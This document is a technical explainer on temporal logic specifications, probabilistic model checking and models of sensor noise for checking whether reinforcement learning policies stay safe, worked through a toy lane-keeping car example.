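# Temporal logic specifications for robustness of reinforcement learning policies under observation noise

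## Policies, sensor readings and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action based on sensor readings. These readings are noisy, so a camera's distance estimate can be wrong or a satellite fix can drift by a metre. The policy then picks an action suited to a state slightly different from the real one. A policy is robust under observation noise if it stays safe despite such errors.

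Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating precisely how events unfold over time, such as "the car never touches the kerb". A model checker is a program that takes such a statement and a mathematical model of the world and the policy, then checks whether the statement holds on every possible run, whereas testing only samples some. A probabilistic model checker also calculates how likely the statement is to hold. Engineers first used these tools on ordinary hardware and software. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), roboticists now want them for learned policies too because neural networks are hard to interpret, do poorly in unfamiliar situations, and fail on inputs crafted by an adversary.

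### The world, the policy and the reading

Nearly all of this work models the world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, defines an MDP as a six-part tuple, written here as (S, s₀, Act, T, AP, L). S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the state where every run begins, and Act is a finite set of actions. T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. AP and L attach labels to the states and are explained below. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached that state.

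The running example is a car driving along a road. The model tracks only its lateral position, a whole number from 0 to 4. Positions 0 and 4 are the kerbs, and the car crashes if it touches either one. The car starts at 2 and has three actions, left, stay and right, which always have their intended effect, so T(3 | 2, right) = 1. Temporal logic needs infinite runs, so a crashed car stays at its kerb, looping from 0 to 0 or from 4 to 4. Volk and colleagues handle the end of a board game in the same way.

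In the textbook definition, which Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use, a policy maps the history of the run so far to a probability distribution over actions. A policy is memoryless if only the last state of that history matters, and deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action. This definition lets the policy see the state. A real policy sees a reading. The distinction matters more than any other in this subject, so it gets fixed letters: the state s is how the world really is, the reading o is what the policy receives, and the policy π maps o to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The lane-keeping policy is memoryless and deterministic:

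| Reading o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action π(o) | right | right | stay | left | left |

Some published work distinguishes the state from the sensor reading. *COOL-MC* (2026), which verifies a trained policy for managing stocks of blood platelets, uses an observation function O to map states to readings, so the action in state s is π(O(s)). In that application O is the identity, so the policy observes the full state. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) addresses the harder case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where several states can produce the same reading and the agent cannot in general tell which one it is in. O is still a function there, so a given state always produces the same reading, which is no longer true under observation noise.

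Once the policy is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make, and what remains of the MDP is a purely probabilistic model called the induced Markov chain. For a deterministic policy, its probability of moving from s to s′ is T(s′ | s, π(O(s))). If the policy picks actions at random, the chain averages over them, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) does:

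T_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | O(s)) · T(s′ | s, a)

Policies with memory also induce a chain, but *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) has to use whole finite histories as the chain's states, and there are infinitely many of them.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, builds the induced chain. It starts at s₀, queries the policy for an action in each state it reaches, and adds only the possible next states under that action. This requires no access to the neural network's internals. In the car example without noise, the car starts in state 2, so the reading is 2, the policy picks "stay", and the next state is 2 again. The procedure then stops, and the induced chain has one state with a loop, compared with five states in the MDP.

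### Formulas about runs

Specifications of what the car should do are built from atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements. AP is the set of these propositions, and the labelling function L gives the set of those that are true in each state. The car needs one proposition, "safe", with L(1) = L(2) = L(3) = {safe} and L(0) = L(4) = ∅. A run s₀, s₁, s₂, … yields an infinite sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a formula is true or false of that sequence. L depends only on the state, so a car that has hit the kerb at 4 is not safe even if its sensor reads 2.

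Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions using the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "implies") and a few operators about time. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) takes only "next" and "until" as basic and defines "eventually" and "always" from them. The table adds "weak until", which, unlike "until", does not require the second condition ever to become true.

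| Formula | Read as | True of the run s₀, s₁, s₂, … when |
|---|---|---|
| p | p now | p is in L(s₀) |
| X φ | next φ | φ is true of the run from s₁ onwards |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | for some j, ψ is true from s_j onwards, and φ is true from s_i onwards for every i < j |
| F φ | eventually φ | (true U φ) holds |
| G φ | always φ | ¬F¬φ holds |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ holds |

Goodall and colleagues illustrate the operators with small examples. If the labels alternate forever between {a} and {a, b}, then G a is true, G b is false and F b is true. The order of G and F matters. If b holds on every other step and nothing else ever holds, G F b is true, because b always holds again later and so holds infinitely often, but F G b is false, because b never begins to hold permanently. The formula a U b requires a to hold at every step until b does. It is true if the labels run {a},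 {a}, {b}, and false if they run {a}, ∅, {b}, because neither a nor b holds on the second step.

The specification for the car is G safe. Without noise, the induced chain has exactly one run, 2, 2, 2, …, whose labels are {safe}, {safe}, {safe}, …, so the policy meets the specification. It also does so if the car starts at 1 or 3, because a single move brings the car back to the middle. The policy's entries for readings 0 and 4 don't affect these results, because an accurate sensor reads 0 or 4 only when the car has already crashed.

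### Safety and liveness

Safety properties, such as G safe, are much easier to check than other properties. Informally, a safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually does. Goodall and colleagues define safety precisely using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite piece of a run such that every infinite run beginning with it violates the property. A safety property is one where every violating run has a bad prefix. For example, 2, 3, 4 is a bad prefix for G safe because the car has already crashed, whatever it does next.

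Unlike a safety property, a liveness property can't be refuted by any finite part of a run, because the run can always continue in a way that satisfies the property. The tutorial's example is a small Pac-Man game with the specification G ¬ghost ∧ F food, which requires the agent to never meet the ghost and to eventually get the food. Meeting the ghost refutes G ¬ghost immediately, but F food can still be satisfied after a million steps without food, since the agent might get it on the next step.

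As that specification shows, one formula can mix both. Manganaris and colleagues have an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and at some point visit the break room. In LTL this is

G F office₁ ∧ G F office₂ ∧ G(busy → ¬conference) ∧ F break

and only the third part is a safety property. "Until" is itself a mixture: a U b is the same as (a W b) ∧ F b, where the weak until is a safety property and the rest is liveness. Goodall and colleagues give a simple recipe for staying on the safety side. Any formula built from atomic propositions and their negations using only ∧, ∨, X and G is a safety property, and a finite-state machine can watch for its bad prefixes.

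### Putting a probability on a formula

The noise-free car has a single run, but most induced chains have infinitely many, some of which satisfy a formula φ while others don't, so the natural quantity to ask for is P(φ), the probability that a run satisfies φ. For the noise-free car, P(G safe) = 1. In general, the probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities of those steps, counting both the world's moves and the policy's choices. In one of Goodall and colleagues' examples, the world makes a move with probability 0.7, the policy then picks an action with probability 0.4, and the world makes a move with probability 0.5, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. These products determine the probability of every set of runs that an LTL formula can describe.

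Model checkers also use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts the probability inside the formula. P≥0.99[G safe] is true in a state if a run starting there satisfies G safe with probability at least 0.99. A PCTL formula is therefore true or false of a state in a Markov chain, rather than of a run as in LTL. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines a policy as feasible if the initial state of its induced chain satisfies the formula.

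PCTL and LTL can each express properties that the other cannot. PCTL formulas can nest probabilities, as in P≥1[G P≥0.9[X safe]], which requires that wherever the run goes, the chance of being safe on the next step is at least 0.9. LTL cannot express this. But PCTL requires a P directly in front of every temporal operator, so P≥0.9[G F office₁] is not a PCTL formula, although G F office₁ is a valid LTL formula. The property G safe can be specified in either language.

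PCTL formally returns only yes or no, but people usually want the probability itself. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* calls a request for this probability a "PCTL query" and notes that PCTL does not formally permit it, although Storm can compute the answer. The paper also writes Pmax and Pmin for the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy can reach. For the car, those would be 1 and 0, since a policy that always moves right crashes in two steps. In the rest of this text, the policy is already trained and fixed while the noise varies, so Pmax(φ) and Pmin(φ) instead mean the highest and lowest probabilities of φ over all the noise that a given model permits.

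The phrase "the policy satisfies the formula" needs some care as well, because authors mean different things by it. Hasanbeig and colleagues count a policy as satisfying φ if P(φ) > 0. This does little harm in their own work, where the aim is to find the policy with the highest probability, but by that standard a car that crashes in 99 runs out of 100 satisfies G safe. Goodall and colleagues ask for P(φ) ≥ 1 − ε, with ε = 0 as the case of hard safety. (Their ε is a tolerated risk, and has nothing to do with the size of a sensor error.)

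In a finite Markov chain, a safety property that holds with probability 1 holds on every possible run. Any run that violates the property has a bad prefix with finitely many steps. If the run is possible, each of those steps has positive probability, so their product is also positive and the property fails with positive probability. Therefore, if P(G safe) = 1, no possible run crashes. A liveness property, however, can hold with probability 1 and still fail on a possible run. For example, a coin tossed forever eventually comes up heads with probability 1, but an endless sequence of tails is possible.

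### Why a reward total is not enough

A policy's expected total reward is not reliable evidence of safety, even when crashes carry a large penalty. Reinforcement learning usually computes this total by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so later rewards and penalties count for less.

With a penalty of 100 for a crash and γ = 0.9, a policy for the car that always crashes can score better than one that rarely does. Suppose the first policy drifts slowly and hits the kerb at step 50 in every run. Its expected discounted penalty is 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.52. If the second hits the kerb at step 2 in one run out of a hundred and otherwise never, its expected discounted penalty is 0.01 × 100 × 0.9², or 0.81. Raising γ to 0.99 ranks these two policies correctly, but a policy that always crashes at step 500 would still score better than the second policy,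 with a penalty of about 0.66 against 0.98.

Treating the penalty as a separate constraint doesn't help much. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer caps the expected discounted cost at some limit, and with a limit of 1 both policies above would pass at γ = 0.9. Goodall and colleagues criticize such caps in general for the same two reasons: a policy can delay its violations far into the future, and a cap on an expectation does not limit the cost of any particular run.

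Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward can avoid this in all environments, even if it depends on the whole history of the run. Their proof concerns reaching a goal, and they note that it adapts easily to safety. The agent makes one choice at the start. Action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, where at each step the agent stays with probability q and otherwise moves to the goal. If p = q = 1, a₁ reaches the goal and a₂ waits forever, so any suitable reward must score a₁ higher by some margin. If p and q are slightly lower, the discounted totals barely change, because the early steps dominate them, and a₁ still scores higher. But a₂ now reaches the goal with probability 1, while a₁ reaches it only with probability p, so the reward favours the wrong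 action. The designer doesn't know the exact probabilities beforehand, and so can't tune the reward to prevent this.

This result applies to discounted totals and does not extend to all rewards. Alur and colleagues show that long-run averages can capture safety. If the reward is 1 per step until the first crash and 0 afterwards, the expected average is exactly P(G safe). For "infinitely often", they found that no single average-reward scheme based only on the labels works in every environment. They left open whether a scheme could be tailored to each set of states and actions, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) later gave such a translation for all of LTL.

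Standard rewards, which depend only on the current transition, have limits of a different kind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers an environment with two states and two actions in each, where every policy is acceptable except the one that picks the second action in both states. Any standard reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal makes the fourth optimal too. If the acceptable policies may differ in score, a standard reward can express this task, but the paper proves that standard rewards still cannot express some others.

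*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. LTL, long-run averages and reward machines (rewards with a finite memory) can each express a task that the other two cannot, so LTL is not the best choice for every task. An LTL objective ranks policies by the probability of satisfying one formula, so it is poorly suited to trading a little comfort for a little speed. It seems sensible to train policies on rewards and check them with formulas.

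A small change in the transition probabilities can also make P(G safe) jump between 0 and 1, which Alur and colleagues use in their proof. Suppose a car has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step. Over an endless run it crashes with probability 1, so P(G safe) = 0. If the chance of crashing is zero, P(G safe) = 1. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) criticizes safety specifications for this sensitivity and proposes discounting the temporal operators. A simpler remedy is to require safety over a fixed number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the same car stays safe with probability of about 0.999. Someone then has to decide how many steps are enough, and that number becomes part of the specification.

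## Models of observation noise

A claim that a policy satisfies G safe under noise is incomplete unless it specifies which readings the noise can produce. The induced Markov chain in the previous section used a function O that gives each state one fixed reading. Researchers replace O in four main ways: with random errors drawn afresh at each step, with worst-case errors inside a bound, with random readings that feed a policy with memory, and with sensor faults that persist. Each choice leads to a different mathematical model of the closed loop, which is the policy and the world together.

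### Noise in the lane example

Suppose the car's sensor adds an error to the true position and clips the result to the range 0 to 4, so −1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 4. Off-by-one noise has errors of at most 1, and off-by-two noise has errors of at most 2. In the random versions, each error has a fixed probability:

| Error | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random off-by-one noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
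| Random off-by-two noise | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

At position 4, random off-by-one noise gives a reading of 4 with probability 0.9, because clipping changes a reading of 5 to 4. The worst-case versions have no probabilities. At any step, the reading can be any value from 0 to 4 within distance ε of the true position, with ε = 1 for off-by-one noise and ε = 2 for off-by-two noise.

The errors matter only if they change the action:

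| True position | Possible actions, off-by-one | Possible actions, off-by-two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, stay | right, stay, left |
| 2 | right, stay, left | right, stay, left |
| 3 | stay, left | right, stay, left |

Off-by-one noise can make the car wander between positions 1 and 3, but it never makes the car steer left at 1 or right at 3, so the car never crashes. Under off-by-two noise, a car at position 1 can read its position as 3 and drive into the kerb.

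### Random errors at each step

*Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) describes random noise with a kernel, a table of probabilities Z(o | s) that the policy reads o when the true state is s. If a sensor adds an error that doesn't depend on the state, Z(o | s) is the probability of the error o − s. This also holds for the car, except where clipping alters the reading.

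At each step the sensor draws a new reading, the policy acts on it, and the world moves from the true state. Averaging over the readings gives the "disturbed" policy, which is the probability of each action in each true state:

⟨π, Z⟩(a | s) = Σₒ Z(o | s) · π(a | o)

The closed loop then moves from s to s′ with probability Σₐ ⟨π, Z⟩(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a). The loop is still a Markov chain over the original states, because each reading depends only on the current state. The fixed observation function in *COOL-MC* is the special case where Z(O(s) | s) = 1. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) builds a chain that accounts for the errors of an object classifier and passes it to existing probabilistic model checkers.

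With accurate readings, the car at position 2 always stays. Under random off-by-two noise, it goes left with probability 0.15, stays with probability 0.7 and goes right with probability 0.15, so the car's deterministic policy behaves like a randomized one.

### Policies that a kernel leaves unaffected

Jarne Ornia and colleagues ask which policies lose nothing to a given kernel. They write J(π) for a policy's expected discounted reward and define the "robustness regret" as the reward that the noise costs:

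ρ(π, Z) = J(π) − J(⟨π, Z⟩)

A policy is κ-robust if ρ(π, Z) ≤ κ, and "maximally robust" if ρ(π, Z) ≤ 0. Constant policies, which ignore the observation, are maximally robust under every kernel because averaging identical action distributions gives the same distribution.

The policies with ⟨π, Z⟩ = π, called fixed points of the kernel, form a larger set. Suppose a sensor confuses 0 with 1 and 3 with 4 but makes no other mistakes. The lane-keeping policy is a fixed point of this kernel because it goes right at both 0 and 1 and left at both 3 and 4. Under random off-by-one noise, however, only constant policies are fixed points. At the position where a fixed-point policy is most likely to go left, its probability of going left is an average that includes the probabilities at the neighbouring positions. The neighbours must therefore have the same probability, and so must their neighbours, all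 the way across the road. The same argument works for the other actions.

A policy can also change under noise without losing any reward. Let V(s) be the expected reward from s without noise, and let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a once and then following π without noise. The "noise disadvantage" is the cost of a single noisy step:

D(s) = V(s) − Σₐ ⟨π, Z⟩(a | s) · Q(s, a)

If D is zero in every state, the policy is maximally robust. The proof is short. With D = 0, the gap between the noise-free and noisy values in any state is γ times the average gap one step later. The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ < 1, it must be zero. Together these results give the paper's Inclusion Theorem:

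constant policies ⊆ fixed points ⊆ policies with D = 0 everywhere ⊆ maximally robust policies

Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for each safe step and nothing after a crash. Under off-by-one noise, the lane-keeping policy is not a fixed point, but D is zero everywhere. This is because a single noisy step leaves the car at position 1, 2 or 3, and the noise-free policy keeps it safe from any of these positions. Under off-by-two noise, D is positive at positions 1 and 3.

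A maximally robust policy in this sense is not necessarily safe. The policy "always go right" is constant, so sensor noise does not affect it, but it crashes in two steps. Maximal robustness also depends on the reward, and if every action earns the same reward in every state, every policy is maximally robust. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that for some other rewards only the fixed points are maximally robust, but their proof omits policies that noise improves. Such policies have negative regret, so they are also maximally robust under the paper's definition.

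The theorem suggests training a policy by keeping its reward close to the best achievable and otherwise pushing the policy towards a fixed point. In a grid world called LavaCrossing, a policy trained with the standard algorithm PPO earned an average reward of 0.95 without noise and 0.50 under uniform noise. A policy trained with the new method earned 0.93 without noise and 0.92 with it. These averages don't directly give the probability of touching the lava.

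### Worst-case errors within a bound

The error probabilities are often unknown. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines the state-adversarial decision process, which needs only a set B(s) of possible readings for each state s. An imaginary adversary ν picks the reading from B(s), possibly at random. The adversary changes only the policy's input, and the resulting action takes effect in the true state. If the car is at 2 and reads 4, it goes left and ends up at 1, not 3.

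With the policy fixed, the closed loop is an MDP whose nondeterministic choices are the possible noisy readings. In state s, the reading can be any o in B(s), and the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | o) · T(s′ | s, a). For deterministic policies, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, simplify this by merging readings that lead to the same action. The choices in s are then the actions in {π(o) : o ∈ B(s)}, as in the table of possible actions for the car. A model checker can compute Pmin(G safe) and Pmax(G safe) over these choices.

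The adversarial model is useful even when nobody is attacking the sensor. If no choice of readings can make the car crash, then it won't crash under any probability distribution over those readings, even if the errors depend on each other. However, the model is pessimistic because it counts a crash that requires an extremely unlikely sequence of errors as much as a common one.

Training against such an adversary is harder than checking a finished policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports that a stationary optimal policy, which depends only on the current reading, may not exist. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, describe finding the worst adversary as NP-hard. This is an obstacle for neural networks that read images, but if the model is small enough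 to list every state and reading, the worst adversary can be found in polynomial time by solving an ordinary MDP.

### Policies with memory

A partially observable MDP also has a kernel Z, but its policy may use the whole history of readings and actions. This can help enormously. A car that knows it started at 2, and knows it has stayed there, can dismiss a reading of 4. In general, the policy can maintain a belief b, which is a probability for each state. After action a and reading o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

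b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that this requires knowing Z. In their setting, the designer can see the true state during training but learns nothing about the noise until the policy is in use.

There can be infinitely many beliefs, so Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, study policies with finite memory. A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory nodes. Each node n has an action α(n), and each reading sends the controller to its next node. The closed loop is a Markov chain over pairs of a state and a node:

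T((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = T(s′ | s, α(n)) · Σ Z(o | s′), summed over the readings o that lead from n to n′

Their kernel may also depend on the action. A car policy that used its last two readings would need 25 nodes, one for each pair of readings, so the chain could have 125 states, not counting a starting node.

Some definitions of a POMDP, such as the one in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, allow only one observation per state. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) note in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that this loses no generality. One can make the observation part of the state, so that the pair (s, o) always produces o.

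### Faults that persist

A kernel that draws a fresh error at each step cannot describe a stuck sensor, because the present reading then depends on earlier ones. The standard remedy is to add a noise mode m to the state. The sensor produces reading o with probability Z(o | s, m), and the mode then changes to m′ with probability D(m′ | m, o). The closed loop is again a Markov chain, now over pairs (s, m):

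T((s′, m′) | (s, m)) = Σₒ Z(o | s, m) · D(m′ | m, o) · Σₐ π(a | o) · T(s′ | s, a)

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) models sensor failure with two modes, "OK" and "failure". At each step, a working sensor fails with probability 1% and a failed one recovers with probability 5%, so sensors are down about a sixth of the time, for 20 steps on average. Another scenario uses probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%, which gives the same share of downtime but average outages of 200 steps. If failures were independent at each step, the same share of downtime would come in outages averaging 1.2 steps.

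Harmless noise can become dangerous if the sensor freezes. Suppose the car has off-by-one noise and its sensor can freeze at its latest reading. The model then needs six modes, one for a working sensor and one for each of the five values at which it can freeze, so there are 30 state-mode pairs. If the sensor freezes at 3 while the car is at 2, the car goes left twice and crashes. The error was 1 when the sensor froze, but it grew to 2 as the car moved.

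The harm from a sensor fault also depends on what the faulty sensor outputs. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) tests robot policies that act on camera images. When two of every seven queries received blank frames, success on one task fell from 1.00 to 0.510, whereas a camera frozen for the whole burst lowered success by at most 0.08. The frozen image may have done less harm because it was still plausible. *MEMBOT* (2025) finds that most earlier work either assumes consistent observations or tests synthetic noise without modelling correlated outages.

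Correlation between errors at different steps can raise or lower the probability of a crash, depending on the length of the run. Suppose the car's sensor has an error that is drawn once at the start and then stays fixed, as with a badly mounted camera. An error of +2 or −2 crashes the car at step 2, and any smaller error lets it settle somewhere safe, so the probability of a crash is 0.1 however long the run is. If the error is instead drawn afresh at each step, the probability of a crash by step 2 is 0.015, but it passes 0.1 at step 10 and approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

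In experiments so far, correlated errors have mostly done more damage than independent ones. *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023) found that errors drawn once per episode affected success and speed more than errors drawn at every step. A little per-step noise seemed to help. In control theory, *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) calls it unclear whether robustness to independent noise sufficiently protects a controller against correlated noise.

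### Noise fixed once or chosen anew

Models of worst-case noise can also differ in whether the adversary must commit to its choices. Bovy and colleagues call this "stickiness" and illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented blade causes drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind can change the probabilities at every step. For sensors, the equivalents might be a scratched lens and shifting glare.

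For a memoryless policy, the distinction often makes no difference. Bovy and colleagues cite an earlier result that the two versions give the same value in MDPs with discounted rewards, provided that the perturbations available in one state don't depend on those chosen in other states. The same holds for G safe in the lane example. Under off-by-two noise, the adversary can crash the car by showing a reading of 3 at positions 2 and 1, and it never gains by varying the reading it shows at a given position.

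When the policy has memory, noise that can depend on that memory can do more harm than noise that can't. Kraske and colleagues show why with a rover that must decide whether to cross a sandy corridor. The rover can cross large smooth sand and small angular sand, but not the other two combinations. It measures grain size and then texture, both imperfectly. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should take the long way round. If it measured the size as "large", a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the corridor. If it mistakenly measured "small", the same false reading sends it the long way, which is safe. Noise that must use the same probabilities after either size reading therefore helps the rover in one case whenever it hurts it in the other, while noise that can depend on the rover's memory can hurt it in both.

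Re-chosen noise includes fixed noise as a special case, so a guarantee against re-chosen noise also holds for fixed noise. Such a guarantee is also easier to check. To find the largest noise a policy can tolerate, Kraske and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for re-chosen noise, but their method for fixed noise may take exponential time.

The order of moves can also matter. In one of Bovy and colleagues' examples, the best achievable reward is 150 if the adversary chooses the transition probabilities before the agent acts, and 30 if it sees the agent's action first. Observation noise comes before the action, so it cannot depend on a policy's random choice in the same step.

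### Which sensors, and how far off

Real policies usually read several features, such as position, speed and heading. Gross and colleagues let the noise change one chosen feature by a whole number of up to ε in either direction, which gives at most 2ε + 1 readings per state. If all n features can be wrong at once, there are up to (2ε + 1)ⁿ readings. With ε = 1 and ten features, that is up to 59,049 readings instead of 3. Checking each feature separately can miss failures that occur only when several features are wrong together. For example, a car that brakes when either of two sensors detects an obstacle will still brake if one sensor misses it, but not if both do.

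When several features can be wrong, a bound on the noise also depends on how distance is measured. Nie and colleagues use the l∞ distance, which is the largest error in any single feature. If four features are each off by 1, the l∞ distance is 1 but the Euclidean distance is 2, so a bound of ε = 1 allows this reading under l∞ and excludes it under Euclidean distance. Both distances also depend on the units, since an error of 1 could mean a metre or a degree.

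The numerical size of an error sometimes has little to do with how serious it is. In the grid worlds of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the integers 0 to 9 encode things like empty space, doors and lava, so a small numerical error can turn one object into another. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that the vast majority of work on faulty sensor data assumes errors within an ε-ball. A blank camera frame, for example, can lie far outside such a ball.

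Kraske and colleagues start from a known kernel and let each probability Z(o | s) change by at most δ, but readings with probability zero must keep probability zero. If the known kernel allows only off-by-one errors, increasing δ can make those errors more frequent but can't produce an off-by-two error.

### Noise elsewhere in the loop

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which estimates perception errors from data, splits the closed loop into four steps. A sensor turns the true state into raw data, a perception system interprets the data, a controller picks an action from the result, and the dynamics turn the state and the action into the next state. The noise enters only at the sensor, so it can affect the next state only by changing the action. Actuator noise would alter the action after the controller chooses it, and uncertain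 dynamics would alter the last step. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests all three separately by adding Gaussian noise to the readings, adding it to the actions, and rescaling the robot's mass.

For a fixed memoryless policy, observation noise is equivalent to a restricted kind of actuator noise, because it can only cause actions that the policy takes at some reading the noise allows. Off-by-one noise cannot make the car go left at position 1, but a faulty steering motor can. A car whose policy is safe under observation noise can therefore still crash because of its actuators.

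A fault that corrupts only the observations can lower return more than a mechanical fault. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) tests a robot arm with either an elbow joint that overshoots by 0.05 radians or a shoulder sensor frozen at −1.5 radians. With the learning algorithm SAC, arms that kept their previously learned parameters had an average return of −2.99 with the faulty joint and −47.88 with the frozen sensor.

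Noise can also affect the monitor, the component that evaluates the propositions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) studies agents that track their progress through a task by detecting events. In one task, a robot must fetch coffee and then visit the office. The robot knows exactly where it is, but if its detector falsely reports coffee, it may go to the office without any. The error affects the robot's behaviour because the policy uses the detected events to choose actions. If the monitor only kept records, the same error would make its verdict wrong but leave the behaviour unchanged.

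*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) finds that checking exactly whether a Markov chain reaches a goal has complexity O(n·2ⁿᵐ) when the chain has n states and m propositions and all its labels are uncertain. The car's five states and one proposition give only 32 possible labellings, but 50 states would give about 10¹⁵, so the method estimates the answer by sampling.

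## Extending atomic propositions to noisy states

The labelling function L gives the propositions that are true in each state. It settles whether the car is safe at position 1, but not whether the car is safe when its sensor reads 1, because that reading can also come from position 0, where the car has already crashed. A formula that mentions readings needs propositions defined on more than states, and so does a monitor that has to judge a run without seeing the true states. Lifting means redefining the propositions for these purposes. There are three main constructions:

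| Lifting | Propositions apply to | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | a state together with a reading | What is true, and what does the reading suggest? |
| Sets | all states within ε of the reading | What must be true, given only the reading and the error bound? |
| Probabilities | a reading together with error rates | How likely is the proposition to be true, given the reading? |

("Lifted model checking", which handles many interchangeable objects in a relational model at once, is a different idea.)

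### Pairs of a state and a reading

A pair (s, o) combines the true state with the reading that the policy receives there. Its labels are:

- every proposition in L(s), with its usual name and meaning
- a proposition "reads-p" for every p in L(o), so "reads-safe" is true when the reading is 1, 2 or 3
- "within-ε", if the distance between s and o is at most ε

A crashed car at position 4 with a reading of 3 has the labels {reads-safe, within-1}. A car at position 1 has {safe, within-1} if its sensor reads 0, and {safe, reads-safe} if it reads 3. "Reads-safe" makes sense here because readings and positions are both numbers from 0 to 4. If the reading is a camera image, L(o) is undefined without a classifier that labels images "safe" or "not safe".

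With random noise, the closed loop becomes a Markov chain over pairs. It starts at (s₀, o) with probability Z(o | s₀) and then moves with probability

T((s′, o′) | (s, o)) = Z(o′ | s′) · Σₐ π(a | o) · T(s′ | s, a)

Under random off-by-one noise, the car can reach nine position-reading pairs, with three readings for each of positions 1, 2 and 3. For G safe alone, the pairs are unnecessary because the smaller chain over positions gives the same probability. They matter when a formula includes propositions about readings. For example, F(¬safe ∧ reads-safe) is true if the car is ever at a kerb while its reading indicates a safe position, and a formula can use "within-ε" to require safety only while the noise stays small.

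"Safe" has to stay attached to the true state. Reading it off o instead can give exactly the wrong answer:

| Noise | P(G safe) | P(G reads-safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Random off-by-one noise | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor frozen at 3 from the start | 0 | 1 |

Under random off-by-one noise, the car never crashes, but "reads-safe" eventually becomes false because the car keeps returning to positions 1 and 3, where the reading is 0 or 4 with probability 0.1. With the sensor frozen at 3, the car crashes at 0 and stays there, but "reads-safe" remains true because the reading is still 3. As a training objective, "reads-safe" would also favour policies that avoid readings that reveal danger.

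Some uncertain quantities should change whether a proposition is true. *Robust Control Policies given Formal Specifications in Uncertain Environments* (Frick, Wood and colleagues, 2017) also defines propositions on pairs, but each pair consists of the state x and a disturbance w, such as the uncertain position of an obstacle. Each proposition is true when x and w satisfy a set of linear inequalities, Pˣx ≤ Pʷw + ρ. Whether a car is clear of an obstacle depends on where the obstacle is, so w belongs in the definition. A sensor error doesn't change where the car or the obstacle is, so the definition of "safe" should not depend on it.

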